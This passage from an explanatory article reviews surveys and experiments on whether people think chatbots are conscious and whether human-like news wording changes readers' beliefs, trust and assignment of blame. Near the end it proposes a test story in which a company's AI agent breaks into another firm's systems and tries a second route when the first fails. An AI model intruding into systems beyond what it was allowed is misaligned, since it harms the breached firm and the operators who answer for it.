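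At least half of AI researchers would count as thinking AI is conscious under the test behind the 67%, because their median estimate was 1%, which is above zero. But hardly anyone would report this as "most AI researchers say AI is conscious".

The AIMS figure of 17% is the closest estimate of how many Americans would say ChatGPT is conscious. It covers robots and AIs of every kind, so some of those people may not have had ChatGPT in mind. Still, one in six adults is a lot of people, and fewer than half of the Ipsos sample said no. Calling the public simply sceptical would leave out the 38% who were unsure.

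The Prolific group matched the census on age and sex but differed from the Ipsos group on 82% of the survey's items, and the traits that Pauketat and colleagues measured did not reliably explain the differences. Prolific users were less likely to say that sentient AI exists, so the 57% from Colombatto's Prolific sample may underestimate how many American adults would answer above 1.

The Polish share has the same weakness as the American one: it combines people who see only a slight chance that ChatGPT is conscious with people who are convinced it is. Older and more educated Poles were slightly more sceptical, and right-leaning Poles were slightly less sceptical.

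The South Korean ratings are the highest in the table, but they are a poor guide to national opinion. About 94% of the participants had a degree, and 70% were in their twenties or thirties. They also answered the general question only after reading 99 passages of the chatbot's writing and rating each for consciousness. Kang and colleagues emphasise that more than 90% saw at least some possibility of AI consciousness, but this again counts everyone above the lowest answer, and fewer than half chose the top two answers.

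All the American answers date from 2024 or earlier. Chatbots have since become far more capable and many more people use them, so the shares may have changed in either direction. Dreksler and colleagues also asked the public and AI researchers how likely it was that conscious AI would exist by future dates. The public's median estimate was 30% for 2034 and 60% for 2100, while the researchers' estimates were 25% and 70%.

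### Does using a chatbot make people believe in it?

In 2023, people who used ChatGPT more often rated it as more conscious. Colombatto told McKenzie that the researchers had expected the opposite, thinking frequent users would come to see it as a tool. The South Korean survey found a similar link, with a rank correlation of 0.31 between how often people used chatbots and how likely they considered AI consciousness. This modest association leaves about nine-tenths of the variation in people's rankings unexplained.

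Using ChatGPT more might make people more likely to believe it is conscious, because it writes like a person. But people who already suspect that it is conscious may find it more interesting and use it more, as Colombatto acknowledged. Enthusiasm for technology could also lead people both to use ChatGPT more and to believe it is conscious. A survey taken at one time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

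In the AIMS survey's Prolific sample, 64% of people had had a conversation with a robot or AI, against 29% in the Ipsos sample, yet a smaller share of the Prolific sample thought that sentient AI existed. This makes it harder to accept that using AI simply leads people to believe it is sentient. The samples also differed in education, religion and politics, so the comparison doesn't show that use makes people sceptical.

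Some experimental evidence supports the first explanation. Colombatto and colleagues cite research in which seeing as few as three answers from an LLM led people to attribute greater mental capacities to it. But this effect on newcomers may fade or reverse with longer use. To find out, researchers would need to randomly assign people to more or less chatbot use over several months and measure their beliefs before and after.

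Ignorance of how LLMs work does not explain the attributions well either. The Polish study suggests that it contributes to them, which fits the study's finding on education. But in South Korea, people who scored higher on six questions about their knowledge of LLMs rated AI consciousness as more likely.

### Which passages seem conscious

The South Korean study focused mainly on the chatbot's text. Kang and colleagues took 99 passages from 39 conversations with Claude 3 Opus. Three researchers scored each passage on eight features, including knowledge, fluency, empathy, expression of the chatbot's own emotions, and "metacognitive self-reflection", which means recognising oneself as a distinct entity and examining one's inner states. The 123 participants, who knew that an AI had written the passages, rated how conscious it seemed in each one. The researchers then calculated which features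 predicted each participant's ratings.

For 82 of the 123 people, the features together predicted the ratings better than chance. Self-reflection was a significant predictor for 39 of these people and emotional expression for 35, and both mostly raised the ratings. Knowledge was also significant for 39, but passages full of facts mostly made the chatbot seem less conscious. This fits the wide gap between experience and intelligence in the American ratings.

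Newspapers quoted the "Sydney" transcript's monologue about a shadow self, which was nearly ideal material by this measure because it combined self-examination with strong emotion. The transcript also included sensible advice about buying a rake, which had neither.

Participants differed widely, which the averages don't show. Kang and colleagues sorted the 82 participants into seven groups, one of which responded mainly to emotion and another mainly to unexpected ideas. Fluent writing made the chatbot seem more conscious to one group and less conscious to another. For a third of participants, none of the eight features reliably predicted their answers, so these people were either reacting to something else or answering without much of a pattern.

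The researchers did not rewrite passages to change one feature at a time. An emotional passage may also have differed from a factual one in its topic or in the question that prompted it, so they cannot fully separate these influences. The study also does not show whether Claude was conscious. Kang and Kim (2026), in *AI models as consciousness attributors*, stress that the cues that sway people need not be the properties that would make a system conscious. An LLM is trained on many human confessions and can produce these cues on request.

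### What an answer expresses

Two people can give the same answer for different reasons. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, distinguishes ten attitudes that might lead someone to say a chatbot is conscious. They range from pretence to delusion, and several involve no belief.

Respondents may give the answer that seems expected. They may also answer out of loyalty to a group, such as an online forum for fans of the companion chatbot Replika. Peters compares this with the American conservatives who told pollsters that Barack Obama was the Antichrist and then went on living as usual. People who enjoy treating a chatbot as a character may keep pretending when a researcher asks. Others may treat chatbots as conscious as a precaution, without concluding that they are.

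The first of these possibilities matters for news style. Peters suggests that the media's frequent use of psychological language for chatbots makes "conscious" look like the expected answer. If so, such language could raise the survey figures without changing what anybody believes. Nguyen and Wischnewski found little mentalistic framing in ordinary news, so the premise is doubtful there. But people also meet this language in advertising and in what chatbots write about themselves. Replika's makers market it as a friend that cares, though they state on a help page that it is not sentient.

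Among people who really believe a chatbot is conscious, Peters distinguishes those who would revise the belief from those who would not. A newcomer who has a fluent conversation with a chatbot and concludes that it is conscious has made a reasonable inference from the available evidence, if better evidence would change their mind. The belief becomes biased when someone protects it from contrary evidence because it is comforting or profitable. In rare cases, it becomes a delusion that damages the person's life.

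Peters then asks when people deserve blame for such an irrational belief, using a test from the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti. A belief is "epistemically innocent" if it significantly helps the person gain or keep knowledge, and if no more rational belief available to them would help in the same way. Peters thinks that some newcomers pass because they cannot make sense of the chatbot any other way, and that some isolated or distressed people pass because their conversations help them keep a coherent sense of who they are. Developers who know how the systems work fail the test, as do people who believe because it makes the conversation more fun.

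The argument works only if we can tell when evidence is strong enough that resisting it is irrational. This is harder for consciousness than for most subjects because experts disagree about what would count as evidence. Peters partly allows for this by accepting that careful people may set different thresholds for belief.

More practically, the list of ten has no clear place for ordinary uncertainty. Peters includes "in-between belief", but that describes people who sincerely say yes while their automatic reactions suggest no. Someone who answers 5 out of 100 isn't saying yes. Peters reports that most participants in recent surveys "claimed that ChatGPT was conscious", citing Colombatto and Fleming and the South Korean study, which asked about Claude, but many of those participants hadn't claimed this. When the AIMS survey offered "not sure" as an answer, more than twice as many people in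 the Ipsos sample chose it as chose "yes".

These surveys all rely on self-reports. Peters suggests adding indirect measures, such as how quickly people associate chatbots with words like "unaware", or whether they feel guilty after insulting one. Guilt is weak evidence of belief, though, since people also cry over characters they know are fictional. A systematic review cited in *The Embodied Hijack* found that users regularly ascribe beliefs and goals to artificial systems while acknowledging that the systems have none. It would be more informative to ask people who gave high ratings for their reasons, show them the best arguments against their view, and see whether they changed their answer or did anything differently because of it.

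## Does human-like wording change what readers believe or whom they trust?

The usual defence of AP's rule depends on two predictions: that human-like wording changes what readers believe about a system's mind, and that this belief changes how they treat the system, such as how readily they follow its advice. If either prediction is wrong, "ChatGPT thinks" may be inaccurate but will not lead to misplaced trust in this way. The argument about responsibility does not depend on either, because a sentence can draw attention away from a company without persuading anyone that its software has a mind.

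### The same system in different words

To test the first prediction, researchers have to change the description but not the system. Inie, Druga and colleagues did this in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), using short pitches for 16 invented products, which they showed to 954 people. Emily Bender, co-author of the rewording guide, was on the team. In one version a restaurant app "understands your dining preferences", and in the other it "creates a model of your dining inclinations". Participants saw two products of the same kind, one in each style, and chose the one they would be more likely to trust.

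Participants chose the human-like description 2,544 times and the plain one 2,441 times, a 51% to 49% split that is well within chance. But of 32 comparisons between individual pairs of products, five were statistically significant, where chance alone would produce one or two. Four favoured human-like wording, for recommendation apps and personal assistants, and one favoured plain wording, for military drones.

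The overall result is weaker evidence than the sample size suggests. In the first round, 258 of 320 people picked the same one of two shopping apps, so wording had little room to affect the choice. The plain versions also kept some human-like language, such as a self-driving truck that "never gets tired or distracted". The researchers measured trust but did not ask what participants believed about the products' minds.

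Plain wording misled some people. One participant trusted an email app with personal data "more than any AI" because its pitch said "automatic pattern matching" instead of "artificial intelligence". Another expected a legal program to be more accurate because "this one doesn't use neural networks", but the researchers had only renamed them "weighted networks". These are isolated comments, but they are a reason not to replace the term "artificial intelligence" altogether, because readers who don't realise that a product uses AI can't apply what they know about AI's faults.

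*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested text closer to the kind AP regulates. The 718 participants, all Americans without a computing background, read seven or eight pages of edited news, publicity and explanatory articles about either LLMs or recommendation systems. In one article, the human-like wording was that nobody fully understands how LLMs "think and make the decisions they do", and the plain wording was that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions about responsibility for harm, loss of human control, the replacement of workers, safety testing and AI's effect on society.

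The researchers compared the two wordings using Bayes factors. The factor in favour of no effect is

BF₀₁ = P(data | no effect) / P(data | some effect),

so a value of 5 means that the data are five times as likely if wording does nothing as if it has an effect of the size the researchers considered plausible. Across both technologies, 12 of 13 outcomes favoured no effect and the other was inconclusive. For the LLM texts alone, seven favoured no effect and five were inconclusive. The last, on whether AI will match human teachers, gave weak evidence of an effect. Readers of the human-like LLM texts did not describe a chatbot in more human terms afterwards either, compared with readers of the plain ones.

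Another 97 people read articles warning of disaster from AI. They became much more negative about its effect on society and less confident in safety testing, so one sitting was enough to change some opinions. An article's claims therefore seem to matter more than its choice of verbs. But Hou and colleagues did not ask participants whether AI systems think or feel, so their null results cover opinions about AI but not beliefs about its mind.

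### When the message changes too

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 Americans to watch either no video or a video of under five minutes that presented LLMs as machines, tools or companions. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 the extent to which LLMs have each of 40 mental capacities.

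| Capacities | Average after companion video | Average in the other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as reasoning and remembering | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, a group that also included intentions and self-awareness | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological, such as feeling tired | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the first two averages by about half a point. The overall effect remained when the researchers excluded five capacities the video mentioned, and it appeared again nine months later among 604 new participants.

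This is good evidence that a short message can change beliefs about an LLM's mind, but the companion video made a claim about what LLMs are. A reporter who writes that a chatbot "thinks" the answer is 12 makes no such claim, or at most a weaker one. The machine and tool videos had no clear effect on these beliefs. That is discouraging for a style rule, because removing human-like wording doesn't remove beliefs readers already hold.

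In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) also varied the claim itself, describing an AI as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Describing it as sentient changed people's reactions more on average, but describing it as autonomous did more to make it seem threatening. If news stories about rogue agents frighten readers, the agents' reported autonomy may be a bigger cause than any suggestion that they have feelings, and reporters cannot leave out the autonomy when it is the news.

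### Who gets the blame

Grammar can change how much readers blame a person. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, cite an experiment about a woman whose candle sets a tablecloth on fire. Readers blamed her more when they read "she toppled the candle" than when they read "the candle toppled". AP's preference for "crash" over "accident" relies on the same kind of effect.

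Petersen and Almor applied the idea to AI. They had 122 students read a short, news-like story about "Dr. A.I.", a program whose advice put several people in hospital and led to a death. In one version the program "made an error when it recommended a dangerous home cure". In the other, the recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I." The students then rated from 1 to 100 how responsible the program, the company and the patients were.

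Petersen and Almor concluded that readers hold the company less responsible when the program is presented as an agent, but the average responsibility scores do not show this. The company scored 72 in the agent version and 69 in the other, while the program scored 50 and 49. The reduction appears only in a statistical model that lets the effect of wording vary with students' experience of AI. Such a model can reveal a pattern that averages hide, but the evidence was modest (p = 0.036), and a study with about 60 people per version can reliably detect only fairly large differences. The stories also differed in more than grammar, since the plainer one gave the company a larger part in events by mentioning "the company's data" where the other referred to what the program "knew".

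An older experiment found a clearer shift in whom readers hold responsible, though not the shift that critics of human-like wording fear. Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) based *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* on a portrait made with AI that sold at Christie's for $432,500 in 2018. They described an art-making AI either as a tool used by an artist or as an artist itself. Readers of the second version held the AI more responsible and the human artist less. But they also held the technologist who created the learning algorithm more responsible, and assigned that person a larger share of the money or fines.

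The technologist's role is the closest to an AI company's, so under agent-like wording, responsibility shifted from the user towards the developer. The wording may not have caused this shift. As Epstein and colleagues acknowledge, the second AI also behaved more independently in the story, and readers could reasonably have responded to that.

Hou and colleagues found no sign that wording changed how participants assigned responsibility when they combined the results for their two technologies. But participants only ranked the user, the developer and the AI system, so anyone who blamed the developer somewhat less but still the most would have given the same answer. The disaster articles didn't change the rankings of users or developers either, so it is unclear whether any text in the study could have.

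### From belief to trust

The second prediction, often voiced as a worry, is that people will trust a chatbot more if it seems conscious. Colombatto and colleagues tested this with the 410 Americans in their 2024 survey. Each participant answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own.

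The advice really came from people who had taken the quiz earlier. It was right 62% of the time, about as often as participants were on their own. Colombatto and colleagues measured trust by how often participants switched answers when the advice contradicted them, which was 58% of the time. Switching did not make their answers noticeably more accurate. The researchers also asked participants how much they trusted ChatGPT's advice, on this task and in general.

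People who rated ChatGPT as more conscious did not switch to its advice more often. The correlation was −0.10, and a Bayesian analysis gave strong evidence against a positive one. But participants who rated it higher on intelligence, such as memory and reasoning, followed its advice more. Those who rated it higher on experience, such as happiness and fear, followed its advice slightly less when intelligence ratings were held constant. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that a system with emotions may seem volatile or biased, and so a poor source of facts.

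People's stated trust did not match how they acted in the quiz. Those who rated ChatGPT as more conscious tended to say they trusted its advice more in general, with a correlation of 0.25. A survey without the quiz would therefore have appeared to confirm the worry.

Of the four verbs on AP's list, "feel" is the easiest to rule out, but the belief it might encourage, that a chatbot has experiences, was associated in this study with slightly less reliance on the chatbot. "Think" and "understand" suggest intelligence, which was associated with more reliance, and their accuracy is the most disputed. It is sensible to trust a capable system on matters it handles well. The danger is misplaced confidence, which a reporter can counter more directly by stating how often the system is wrong than by avoiding these verbs.

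None of this shows that beliefs about ChatGPT's mind caused anyone to take its advice, because the researchers measured those beliefs but did not change them. Someone with good past experience of ChatGPT might both rate it as intelligent and follow its advice. About half the participants took the quiz before giving their ratings, so some may have concluded that ChatGPT was intelligent because they had just agreed with it. Quiz questions about population are also a poor guide to how people treat advice about a marriage or an illness, where an apparent capacity for feeling could make them more willing to follow a chatbot.

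Chen and colleagues assigned the videos at random, so their experiments provide some of the missing evidence about cause. In the second experiment, participants answered eight factual questions with help from "Theta", an invented LLM. Those who had watched the companion video agreed with Theta 77% of the time, compared with 74% to 76% in the other groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The companion video raised beliefs about LLMs' minds but did not measurably raise reliance on their answers. In the first experiment, people who saw the companion video reported less trust in LLM output than those who saw the tool video.

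The machine video, which explained how an LLM generates text, had one useful effect. When Theta's answers contradicted themselves, people who had watched the video agreed with Theta 57% of the time, compared with 62% for all participants. This result supports AP's advice to report how these systems work more than it supports a rule against particular verbs.

### Reading about a chatbot and using one

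Nearly nine in ten of Hou and colleagues' participants had already used a chatbot. A regular user sees many replies in which the program calls itself "I", answers follow-up questions and apologises. *The Embodied Hijack* gives an evolutionary reason to expect these conversations to influence users more than a single article does. Until recently, only living beings could hold a fluent, responsive conversation, so people react to one as a sign of a mind even when they know they are talking to a program. The paper's author, Sheila Macrine, concludes that redesigning interfaces will do more than educating users.

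The evidence is mixed on whether a chatbot's conversational style leads people to attribute a mind to it. Among people who had watched Chen and colleagues' video presenting LLMs as companions, those who had worked through Theta's answers rated LLMs' cognitive abilities lower than those who had not. But Theta's answers were fixed passages, half of them self-contradictory, so reading them was very different from having a friendly conversation. In Colombatto and colleagues' data, higher consciousness ratings were correlated with more use of companion apps such as Replika, but not with more use of ordinary chatbots. This fits the idea that conversational style matters, although people who already believe chatbots are conscious may be more drawn to companion apps.

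News has more influence on what people believe about things they cannot see for themselves. People can't learn by talking to a chatbot whether a company's AI agent broke into another firm's systems, or whether an employee ordered it to. If the wording of a single sentence affects readers at all, it probably does so in reports of events like that, and it probably affects whom they blame more than what they believe about AI consciousness.

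A direct test of AP's rule would therefore use such a report in two wordings. In one, the agent "wanted" access and "decided" to look for another way in. In the other, it tried a second route after the first failed. Both versions would name the company in the same places and include its statement that nobody had ordered the intrusion. The software would remain the subject of the sentences, since AP's rule is about attributing human characteristics to it, not about active verbs in general. A third version, with the company's staff as the subject, could test Bender and Inie's stricter advice.

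Researchers should measure comprehension as an outcome. Hou and colleagues used it to screen participants, removing those who got fewer than seven of nine questions right. Their final sample left out 38 of the 200 people assigned the plain LLM texts and 25 of the 200 assigned the human-like ones. The gap could be chance, but if plain wording is harder to follow, removing people who misunderstood the texts hides that problem. Researchers should ask readers what the software did, who was running it and whether anyone had told it to do so.

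Readers would then rate the agent's intelligence and its capacity for experience separately, and rate the blame due to the company, the user and the software on three independent scales. Detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation takes about 1,600 readers per version, but effects that small matter when millions of people read the news. Another group could talk to a chatbot for the same amount of time, so that the researchers could compare how much conversation and reading change beliefs. To test whether the effects of wording accumulate, the researchers would have to send the same people stories in one style for several months.
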